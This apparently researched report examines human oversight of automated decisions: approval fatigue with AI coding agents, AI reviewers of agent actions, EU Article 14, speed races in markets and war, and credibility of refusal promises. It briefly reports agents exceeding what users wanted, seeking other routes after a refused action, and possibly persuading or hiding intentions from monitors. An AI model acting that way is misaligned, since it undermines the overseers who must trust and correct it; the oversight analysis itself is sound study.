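The same article reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so people are willing to refuse an AI's draft in some circumstances. A plan usually arrives before the work has started, in readable prose, and Claude can write another in minutes, whereas a permission prompt interrupts the work, and a developer may face hundreds in a day. Anthropic didn't test which of these differences matters.

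Many users stop answering approval prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that 80 involved automatic approval. In 31 reports, some of which also involved automatic approval, the user had approved a prompt that showed the command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

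Some users may have found a better way to supervise. According to the news site The Decoder, an Anthropic study found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong, which is possible only if one person can follow what the agent is doing.

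### Automation bias

Extra reviewers wouldn't solve the whole problem because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly, even when there is time to. According to Naito's summary of the research, trust in AI is a major cause of this bias, and giving people explanations has often failed to reduce it. People also tend to believe text that is easy to read, and AI systems write fluently whether or not they are right.

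Reviewers also check less when errors are rare, and miss a larger share of them. Suppose 10% of a planner's plans are faulty and reviewers catch 80% of the faults, so 2 in every 100 plans slip through. The planner then improves until only 2% of its plans are faulty, but reviewers check less and catch only 30% of the faults, so 1.4 in every 100 slip through. If the better planner also drafts three times as many plans, 4.2 faulty plans slip through for every 2 that did before.

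Bartolucci and Vivo show that reviewers may check less even when they aren't biased toward trusting the software. When plans are waiting, each extra minute spent on one delays all the others, so a sensible reviewer examines only the plans that look riskiest and spends less time even on those. Training people to distrust the software wouldn't change this, because the backlog causes it.

It is hard to know how large these effects would be in a hospital. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on human oversight of AI either uses artificial checking tasks or is conceptual.

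### Sampling, sorting and AI reviewers

Reviewers who can't read every plan can read a random sample. If one plan in 20 has the same fault, a sample of 30 will include at least one faulty plan 79% of the time, and a sample of 90 will do so 99% of the time. Sampling helps an organisation decide whether to keep the planner, but three quarters of the plans still take effect unread, so there is only a one-in-four chance that anybody reads a disastrous plan first.

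Sampling also works only if reviewers notice errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known errors among the plans and counting how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic's test with the dangerous command was an exercise of this kind, and its result suggests that an organisation shouldn't assume its reviewers will catch most errors.

Sorting actions by risk saves more time. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can work without approval inside a sandbox, a restricted area where its commands can do limited damage. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. A second AI agent reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to proceed for four of those and asked the user about the other three.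 At 30 seconds per request, a person would need six hours to review all 720 but only a minute and a half to review three.

The weak point of sorting plans by risk is the threshold, because an overloaded organisation can always clear its queue by calling more plans low-risk. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore proposes a maximum load for each reviewer. Above that load, the organisation must slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Slowing down protects the quality of review, but it brings back the problems caused by stopping unread plans.

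AI reviewers have the strongest results. In the test with 1,053 people, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, which people had mostly approved. It did somewhat worse on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. In most of those misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

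Anthropic also hides Claude's explanations from the checking model, so that Claude can't persuade it to approve something. But both models come from Anthropic and might share a preference gap. A slightly unfair rota is also harder to recognise as harmful than a command that deletes a database. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer doesn't protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

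AI help doesn't necessarily make the human workload manageable. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study of developers, found no support for the idea that using AI for review removes the difficulty of handling the extra volume AI creates. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, AI can rescue an overloaded team only if checking its drafts and fixing the errors that checking misses takes less time than doing the work by hand.

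People can also refuse in advance. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a tool that lets users set lasting limits on an agent, such as a ban on opening files outside the project folder. Of its 16 participants, 13 had been clicking "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. With the tool, participants gave limited permissions 3.5 times as often. A person writes a rule once, and software applies it to every later request. This works for objections that people can state beforehand. The coordinator can ban three night shifts in a row, but she can't list every way a rota might be unfair.

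Refusing a single action may not stop an agent, since agents usually look for another route to the same end. In its automatic mode, Claude Code limits this by stopping to ask the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the run.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

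Naito objects that rules like this assume reviewers have enough capacity. Article 14 doesn't say how many decisions one person may oversee or how long each should take, and it has no general rule for unread output. An organisation with five reviewers and 120 plans an hour could give all five the power to stop the system and still leave most plans unread. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept this as effective oversight.

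The requirement doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards were late. The requirement will now apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

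Even then, the rule would not cover many of the plans in this section. Annex III covers systems that allocate work according to people's behaviour or personal traits, so a rota program that considers only leave, contracts and eligibility might not count as high-risk. Most coding agents probably wouldn't count either.

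## What happens to refusal when rivals act at machine speed?

An organisation that slows its AI agents down so that people can read their plans may lose out to a rival that doesn't. Each side then shortens its review window, the time between a plan's arrival and when it takes effect, even though both would prefer a longer one. Financial markets have had this problem for years and have a partial remedy, but it would be hard to copy in war.

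### Why both sides choose speed

Suppose two hospitals hire temporary doctors from the same agency, and each uses software to draft its bookings. A hospital is slow if its coordinator reads the draft before the software books anyone, and fast if the software books at once. If both are slow, each gets a rota worth 3 points. If only one is fast, it hires the best doctors while the other is still reading, and gets 4 points to the other's 0. If both are fast, neither gains an advantage, and each gets an unchecked rota worth 1 point.

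| | Hospital B is slow | Hospital B is fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital A is slow | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Hospital A is fast | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Hospital A does better by being fast whatever B does. It gets 4 points instead of 3 if B is slow, and 1 instead of 0 if B is fast. The same is true of B, so both are fast and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by being slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both coordinators still have the right to refuse a draft, but just stopping to read one now loses doctors, even if they would have approved it.

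The result depends on the numbers. If the drafts were so good that checking them added almost nothing, two fast hospitals might get 3.5 each, and speed would be the right choice for both.

The hospitals compete every month, which gives them a reason to hold back. Suppose both stay slow until one discovers that the other has been fast, and from then on both are fast. If each hospital values next month δ times as much as this month, staying slow for good is worth 3/(1 − δ) and going fast is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). So staying slow is at least as good when δ is 1/3 or more, a threshold most hospitals would easily meet.

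The arrangement works less well if cheating is hard to detect. A coordinator who finds the best doctors already booked can't tell whether the other hospital booked them without reading the plan or just has a quick reader. If she needs k months to find out, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/3. With δ at 0.9, the arrangement holds if the delay is ten months but not if it is eleven.

A common rule can work even if the hospitals care only about this month. If a health authority fined them more than 1 point for booking unread drafts, each would do better to read its drafts, whatever the other did. If the authority caught only one case in ten, the fine would have to exceed 10 points. Or the agency could collect requests until noon and then allocate all the doctors together, so that nobody gained by asking at nine.

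### The crash of 6 May 2010

The CFTC and SEC, the American regulators of futures and shares, published the official account of the crash, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes it and adds its own analysis of trading records. The two accounts aren't fully independent, because the regulators drew on an early version of the paper.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its earlier level, so the program sold faster as volume rose. The price fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. By the end of that fall, buyers' standing orders were less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

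In Senate testimony for the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-Mini market, Duffy (2010) described a final drop of 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second. No person could have approved or refused anything in that time. The drop triggered the exchange's automatic safeguard, which stopped trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

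The pause applied only to the E-Mini. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 individual securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Many of these trades came from small investors' orders.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second, did not cause the crash but made it worse. These firms often take the last few contracts at the best price just before it moves, so slower traders get a worse price. That makes it riskier for traditional dealers to stand ready to buy, so they hold back, and a large sale can overwhelm them. The researchers could not measure this cost directly because the CFTC cut off academic access to the data.

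They oppose taxes on fast trading, which they expect firms to pass on to the slowest investors. They recommend short pauses followed by an auction, in which the exchange matches all orders together. Like the agency's noon allocation, the auction removes the advantage of being first.

Five seconds is long enough for trading programs to respond but too short for most people. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the two regulators said the pause had worked well on the day but could be too short after a major news event.

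### Did longer trading halts work?

After the crash, regulators and exchanges introduced price bands that pause trading in an individual share when its price moves too far too quickly. They also revised the market-wide halts that had existed since 1988. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all American share trading stops for 15 minutes. It can stop again at 13%, and at 20% it ends for the day.

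The 7% rule stopped the market four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group (2021), made up of exchanges and large trading and investment firms, studied these halts.

| Date | Time of the halt | S&P 500 at the close, against the previous close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | −12% |
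| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

Prices became steadier soon after each reopening, and every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of each halt ending. The price bands then paused trading in many individual shares, more often because they were rising too fast than because they were falling too fast. The group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But its members run the halts or trade under them, and nobody can observe what the market would have done without the halts. The market still closed more than 7% down on three of the four days, because a halt gives investors time to think but doesn't change bad news.

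Critics worry about a "magnet effect", in which traders who see a halt coming may rush to sell before it. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders instead held back just before the halts in March 2020, though the federation represents the exchanges. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the threshold for a halt. MIT Sloan describes a model by the economist Hui Chen and co-authors in which having a halt rule generally lowers prices. Chen also questioned whether the market needed so many pauses when the bad news was real.

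The CME did not receive the automatic halt messages, so its staff stopped trading by hand after hearing the news on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts. An automatic halt is a refusal that people decide on in advance and software carries out faster than they could. Each firm loses little by stopping because its competitors have to stop too.

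### Patriot missiles in 2003

An army can't rely on an exchange to stop both sides. Repetition may not help either, because a country that loses the first round badly may have no chance to retaliate in the next.

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) gives the time limits for crews of the American Patriot missile-defence system in Iraq as 3 to 4 minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and 6 to 7 for another. It compares failing to fire, which might allow thousands of deaths, with wrongly firing at a friendly aircraft, which would kill fewer than ten people. If the two mistakes killed 1,000 and 10 people, a crew that wanted to minimise deaths would fire whenever it thought the chance of a real missile was above about 1%. Because wrongly refusing could kill so many more people than wrongly firing, the crew has reason to approve almost anything the system proposes.

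The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed how Patriot performed in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. But in two incidents, Patriot units fired at coalition aircraft that the system had classified as incoming missiles, killing three crew members. In a third, an American aircraft's crew fired on a Patriot battery they mistook for an enemy one.

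Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The board thought this suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were nine missiles among 41,000 friendly flights. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they made three million observations and the software mistook one in a million for a missile, there would be three false alarms alongside the nine real ones.

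Besides automation, the board blamed a poor system for identifying friendly aircraft and weak communication between units, and said the data often weren't good enough to establish exact causes. An Army briefing had already recommended operating Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The board called for more operator control and for safe corridors in which aircraft could return. These corridors protect pilots without giving the crew more time, because commanders make the decision before the aircraft takes off.

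In a 2017 paper published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a psychologist who had worked on the Patriot missile system since the late 1970s wrote that the human side of automation is often the hardest part to get right.

### A thousand targets in a day

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, American planners were still using Claude in the Maven Smart System. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The Center for Strategic and International Studies counted 300 to 500 a day once the campaign settled, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Some of these counts may include Israeli strikes.

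Striking a thousand targets in a day doesn't by itself show that officers approved strikes blindly. That pace is one target every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at once. If each review took half an hour, 63 people each working one eight-hour shift could have done them all, and planners may have approved many targets before the war began.

A claim about staffing is more worrying. According to Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of reporting by the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, about 20 people could now do in hours what had taken 2,000 analysts weeks. If only 20 people on eight-hour shifts had handled the first day's targets, they would have had less than ten minutes per target. The comparison may describe an earlier trial in one Army corps rather than the war. The Pentagon and Palantir, which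 built Maven, declined to tell Newsmax how the system had performed.

NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026) reported that people approved the strikes. A spokesman for US Central Command said AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". But Maven supplied much of what an approver would need to judge a strike. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, drawing on the Washington Post and the Guardian, reports that Maven suggested and ranked targets, gave coordinates, recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds. An officer who relied on that legal assessment was trusting the same system that had proposed the target.

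On the first day a missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. State media said it killed 165 people, many of them children. Money.bg reports that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found that an American Tomahawk had probably hit the school, and that sources familiar with the findings blamed out-of-date coordinates. Public satellite images showed that a wall had separated the building from the neighbouring military site since about 2017. These findings don't establish that AI chose the target, and old coordinates could also mislead a slow, entirely human process. But someone with time to check a recent image could have caught the mistake.

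### Does speed save lives?

In 2003, Patriot crews saved lives by stopping missiles that no slower procedure could have stopped. Supporters of AI in attack can argue that a faster force destroys a launcher before it fires, and that analysts have more time for judgement when they don't have to search drone footage frame by frame. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) argues that such tools don't lessen the need for human judgement in war. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) accepts that AI sped up the campaign but argues that analysts must know when to question its recommendations.

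This argument depends on commanders using the time they save to check targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. A commander under fire has good reason to use a saved hour for more strikes, and it is the same reason the hospitals book doctors without reading the drafts.

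The earliest evidence doesn't support the claim that AI makes strikes safer for civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, which records civilian casualties, Shabibi (2026) studied American strikes in Somalia from the period when the military began using AI in targeting. He found that civilian harm increased and saw no evidence that AI had reduced it. The increase could have had other causes, and those systems were much cruder than the ones the military used in Iran.

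Much of the disagreement is about which decisions need to be fast. One way to tell is to ask what would change if the approver took another hour.

| Decision | What changes in an hour | Who sets the pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firing at an incoming missile | The missile lands | The enemy |
| Striking a mobile launcher | It may fire or move away | Mostly the enemy |
| Striking a building that has stood for years | Usually little, unless surprise matters | Mostly the attacker |
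| Selling $4.1 billion of futures | The price may rise or fall | The seller |
| Booking temporary doctors | The other hospital may hire them | Both hospitals |

Commanders had some reason to hit fixed targets quickly on the first day in Iran, because surprise mattered, but they had less reason in the third week. By then, requiring an officer to check a recent image of every building would have delayed few urgent strikes. A similar rule for Patriot missile defenses would have let incoming missiles through.

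### Could fast systems start a war by accident?

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares a possible "flash war" to the 2010 stock market flash crash. If several countries automated their defences, one system's mistake could set off attacks and counter-attacks too quickly for people to stop them. The market recovered within the hour, but a war might do irreversible damage. Nobody can cancel a missile strike the way options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that went through after the halts in March 2020.

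*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), by Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, describes a less direct route, which doesn't require a machine to launch anything by mistake. Because machines react faster than people, a country with autonomous weapons might win a conventional war very quickly. A country that feared this could turn to nuclear weapons earlier, with less time for the deliberation that might stop it. They add that autonomous systems could also buy time. For example, software that assessed a warning in seconds could leave a president more of the few minutes available to decide.

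Scharre told the Washington Post that AI lets the military develop target packages "at machine speed rather than human speed", but that it makes mistakes and people need to check its output when lives are at stake.

The danger may be greatest in cyberattacks, because a government may not know who or what is attacking it. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on another country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, because automated exchanges could escalate before anyone intervened. A hotline would help only if both sides' systems had stopped or slowed enough for people to talk.

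### Human control of nuclear weapons

In May 2024 Paul Dean, an American arms control official, said the United States had made a "clear and strong commitment" to human control of its nuclear weapons, and asked China and Russia to say the same (Asia Financial, *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms*). That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). China's foreign ministry published a similar statement, according to Diyalog Gazetesi's *Tarihi adım*.

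Neither government gave up anything it was known to be doing. This promise may still be easier to keep than one about trading or air strikes, because a country whose weapons would survive an attack gains little from an instant decision. In the hospitals' game, this is like cutting the reward for being fast against a slow rival from 4 to 2. Slow is then the best reply to a slow rival, even without a fine. But fast is still the best reply to a fast rival, since 1 beats 0, so each side must believe the other is slow. Statements and hotlines can support that belief without enforcing anything. If conventional war became as fast as Horowitz and colleagues fear, the reward for speed could rise again.

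Governments have since repeated the principle without agreeing on how to check compliance. Pravda.ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, a weak source, reports that a UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025 called for exclusive human control of nuclear command systems, and that no nuclear-armed state supported it. It also notes that satellites can't monitor software. Experts it cites propose physical separation instead, such as one-way data links into command centres and launch systems that need two mechanical keys.

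When President Trump met Xi in September 2026, the Chinese summary said that "AI must be kept under human control". The American summary announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks notes that these have no means of enforcement or verification, and sees them as ways to reduce the risk of misunderstanding, like some Cold War arrangements between Washington and Moscow.

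The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this or how much involvement would be enough. Jiang had asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries couldn't use the same words for very different practices. Under Bessent's wording, the first day's strikes on Iran would already comply, because a person approved them, however little time that person had.

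## Why are promises to refuse hard to keep?

A promise to refuse bad plans is easy to keep until a bad plan arrives. Keeping it may then do more damage than breaking it, and anyone who foresees this won't believe the promise. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the policy that is best when announced is no longer best when it has to be carried out. Governments' promises not to rescue failing banks are the best-documented case.

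### Houses on a flood plain

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. It could announce that it will never build levees there, but once the houses exist, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People know this, so they build there, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

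Suppose that 100 families would each gain 2 by building on a flood plain instead of on higher ground, that a flood would do 8 in damage to each house, and that levees cost 500. If the families believe the government won't build levees, none of them will build on the plain. Otherwise they all will, and the government will then spend 500 to prevent 800 in damage. That is its best choice at that point, but the country ends up 300 worse off, because the families gained only 200.

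The problem isn't short-sightedness. Kydland and Prescott assume a government that considers the whole future each time it decides. It goes wrong because the families chose where to live by predicting its later policy. If π is the later policy and x is what people did earlier, then

effect of π on the result = effect with x fixed + (effect of x on the result) × (effect of π on x)

A government that decides after the houses are up sees only the first term, because nothing it does now can change where people built.

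Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, the best policy is to let everybody copy it, but if inventors expected that, fewer of them would invent anything. Governments avoid this problem with a law that fixes the length of a patent in advance. Kydland and Prescott thought economic policy needed similar rules. In their main example, a government tries to reduce unemployment by letting prices rise faster than people expect. People learn to expect this, so inflation ends up higher and unemployment doesn't fall.

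The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes a flat rule, such as no flood relief ever, from a rule that sets out in advance different responses to different circumstances. The flat rule is easier to understand but harder to keep when a town is under water. A law against building on the flood plain would avoid the problem, because it applies before there are any houses to save.

### Continental Illinois, Lehman Brothers and AIG

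Governments want a bank's lenders to expect losses if it fails, because lenders who expect a rescue have little reason to care how the bank uses their money. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, explains in its draft *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020) that such lenders charge large banks less and that the banks then take too much risk, a problem economists call moral hazard.

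In 1984 American deposit insurance covered $100,000 per depositor, and anyone with more in a bank risked losing the excess. Regulators had enforced this limit two years earlier, when Penn Square, a small Oklahoma bank, failed and its uninsured depositors took losses. Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank among the ten largest in the country, had bought about $1 billion of Penn Square's loans. When foreign depositors began to withdraw their money from Continental in May 1984, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) announced that it would protect all depositors and general creditors in full, because it feared for the many smaller banks that kept money there. Shareholders lost almost everything, so only the bank's lenders benefited from the broken promise. That September a senior regulator told Congress that the government would not let the eleven largest banks fail, which led people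 to expect similar protection at other large banks.

In March 2008 the US government helped to rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns. But in September Treasury officials told Wall Street's bankers that they would put no public money into its rival Lehman Brothers, although no law required them to refuse, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. A day later the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had guaranteed huge amounts of other firms' mortgage investments, in exchange for almost 80% of the company.

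The officials said that AIG had enough collateral for a loan and Lehman did not. Some economists who have examined Lehman's accounts dispute this. If the officials were right, they let Lehman fail because they had no legal alternative, so its failure is little evidence of their willingness to refuse. In either case, the refusal set off a panic that showed how much damage a refusal could do, so it didn't make the next one more believable. Within three weeks Congress had approved $700 billion to support the financial system.

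### Failing together

A levee that isn't worth building for one house on the flood plain is worth building for 63. Banks can also benefit from failing together. In *Too many to fail*, Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007) model two banks that each choose which of two industries to lend to. If only one fails, the other buys it. If both fail, the only buyers are outsiders who would run them less well, so the regulator may prefer to rescue them.

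If each of the two industries collapses one year in ten, independently of the other, banks that lend to different industries fail together one year in a hundred, while banks that lend to the same industry fail together one year in ten. Owners lose a bank that fails alone but can keep a stake in one that is rescued in a joint crisis. A bank that values the rescue therefore has a reason to lend to the same industry as its rival, which makes joint crises ten times as common. The chance to buy a failed rival cheaply gives it a reason to lend to a different industry. The regulator could also make rescues less attractive by taking most of the owners' shares, but owners with a small stake have less reason to avoid bad loans.

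Small banks have a stronger reason to copy than large banks do. A large bank gains from being different because it can buy a small bank that fails, but a small bank can't buy a large one. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite research showing that American regional banks followed 24 large banks into lending to poorer countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84. The regional banks may also have copied for other reasons, such as managers' fear of looking worse than their peers.

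Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, show how the same thing can happen with risky borrowing. A central bank that cuts interest rates to help banks in trouble also makes borrowing cheap for poor projects and loses credibility. This harm is about the same whether few banks are in trouble or many, so the cut is worthwhile only if many are. A bank that relies on short-term debt while its rivals are careful will therefore get no help. But a careful bank among reckless ones gives up profit for safety that the central bank would have provided anyway. By January 2007, ABN Amro's off-balance-sheet vehicles had short-term paper outstanding worth twice the bank's equity.

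Breaking up large banks would not help in this model, since many small banks with the same debts would force the same rescue. Farhi and Tirole would instead limit short-term debt before a crisis. If supervision is expensive, they would apply it first to the institutions the authorities would be most tempted to save.

### A hundred hospitals and one planner

Organisations that share an AI planner could fall into a similar trap. Suppose a hundred hospitals use the same one, and a health authority approves or refuses each new version for all of them. A hospital can keep a backup, such as a tested spreadsheet and a trained clerk, for 1 a year. Each year the vendor has an even chance of submitting a harmful version, which would do 300 of harm to patients in total if approved. If the authority refuses it, the planner stops, and each hospital without a backup loses 6. The authority wants to minimise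 the total loss, so it refuses a harmful version only when the hospitals would lose 300 or less between them.

| Hospitals without a backup | Cost of refusing | What the authority does | What a backup saves its owner in an average year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | Refuses | 3 |
| 25 | 150 | Refuses | 3 |
| 50 | 300 | Refuses | 3 |
| 51 | 306 | Approves | 0 |
| 100 | 600 | Approves | 0 |

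If every hospital keeps a backup, the authority can refuse at no cost. The hospitals expect it to, so each is willing to pay 1 for a backup to avoid an average loss of 3. If no hospital keeps one, refusing would cost twice as much as the harm, so the authority approves. The hospitals expect that too, so none buys a backup it would never need. Either situation can last indefinitely. The first costs 100 a year in backups, while the second causes 150 a year in harm to patients. But no hospital can bring about the first situation alone, because refusal would still cost 594 if only one hospital had a backup.

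The authority's promise to refuse harmful versions works if hospitals half believe it. If a hospital thinks the authority will refuse a harmful version with probability p, a backup costs 1 and saves it 3p on average, so it buys one when p is above one third. After the authority has publicly approved one harmful version, p could easily be below one third.

The authority might then try to restore its credibility by refusing once, even though no hospital has a backup. This adds 300 to that year's loss. If all the hospitals believe it from then on and buy backups, everyone together saves 50 a year. At 10% interest, that is worth 500 if it lasts forever, so the refusal is worthwhile in the long run. But the first nine years of savings are worth only about 288, so an official who counts only what happens during her time in office would need to stay ten years for the refusal to be worthwhile. She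 would also have to be sure that one refusal would convince everybody, and the refusal to rescue Lehman had the opposite effect.

Requiring backups is easier. If 50 hospitals must have them, refusal never costs more than 300, so the authority will refuse, and the other 50 will buy backups without being told to. But it can matter which hospitals the rule covers. Suppose a refusal would cost one large hospital group 320 by itself. As long as that group has no backup, the authority will always approve, so the group never needs one and the other hospitals' backups are useless. The rule has to include that group, as Farhi and Tirole would advise.

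### What the reforms after 2008 achieved

After the crisis, governments tried to make it less damaging to let a large bank fail. They required the largest banks to hold more capital and to issue bonds that the authorities can turn into shares. In a "bail-in", the authority cancels the old shares and converts these bonds, so that the bank's investors pay for its recovery and the bank stays open. Banks and regulators also had to write plans for "resolution", the process of managing a failure so that essential services continue.

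The Financial Stability Board (2021) found that the reforms had made banks sturdier and easier to resolve, seemed credible to investors, and had benefited society overall. But it acknowledged that its evidence was indirect, because few banks had gone through resolution. It had mostly used market data to infer what investors expected. The pandemic didn't provide conclusive evidence either, because governments supported the whole economy on a scale that protected the banks.

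According to the 2020 draft, credit rating agencies in several countries had stopped assuming that the state would stand behind large banks, and investors charged riskier banks more for bonds that a bail-in would convert. Yet only three systemically important banks, those whose failure could damage the wider system, had gone through resolution in recent years, and governments were still using public money to support small and medium-sized banks. Large banks could still borrow more cheaply than others, and their advantage was at least as large as before the crisis. It had shrunk since 2012, but comparing it with the years before 2008 is difficult because investors then were underestimating risk.

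The economist Martin Hellwig was less convinced. In *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis* (2021), he argued that too-big-to-fail was still a problem and that the draft took too narrow a view of equity, the owners' own money in a bank. A bank with plenty of equity has to sell fewer assets after a loss, so it does less harm to the rest of the system. In the hospital game, this would be like reducing the loss of 6 from each refusal.

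### Silicon Valley Bank

Four banks with combined assets of more than $1 trillion failed or needed rescue in 2023, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026). The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) describes how the authorities responded.

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology firms and took most of its deposits from them and their investors. On 9 March customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and they were about to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning, when California's regulator closed the bank. The FDIC insured deposits up to $250,000. It told customers with more than that in the bank that they would receive part of the money above that limit within a week and a certificate for the rest.

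American law makes that position hard to abandon. The FDIC has to deal with a failed bank in the cheapest way unless two thirds of its board, two thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and the Treasury secretary agree that this would seriously harm the economy. The Treasury secretary must consult the president first. They agreed within two days, and on 12 March they extended protection to every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had failed that day. The FDIC estimated that protecting the uninsured deposits cost $15.8 billion, which other banks have to repay through a special levy.

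The authorities feared that uninsured depositors would run from other banks. The Financial Stability Board found that the authorities had acted less because of the two banks' size than because other banks had similar business models or funding. This is close to what Acharya and Yorulmazer described, although nothing suggests that the banks had planned it. The rescue covered only depositors. Shareholders still lost their investments, and most senior executives lost their jobs.

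### Credit Suisse

Switzerland had a much better plan. Its regulator, FINMA, had spent months preparing to resolve Credit Suisse and had valued the bank twice. Foreign regulators had seen near-final documents and confirmed that they were ready. A full bail-in on Sunday 19 March would have wiped out the shareholders, turned more than 50 billion Swiss francs of loss-absorbing debt into capital, and let the bank reopen on Monday with a very high capital ratio of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets.

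The government instead supported a takeover by UBS, the other big Swiss bank. It guaranteed UBS against up to 9 billion francs of losses, backed large central bank loans and passed an emergency decree that denied both banks' shareholders a vote on the deal. Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs, while holders of 16 billion francs of its riskiest bonds got nothing, although shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything.

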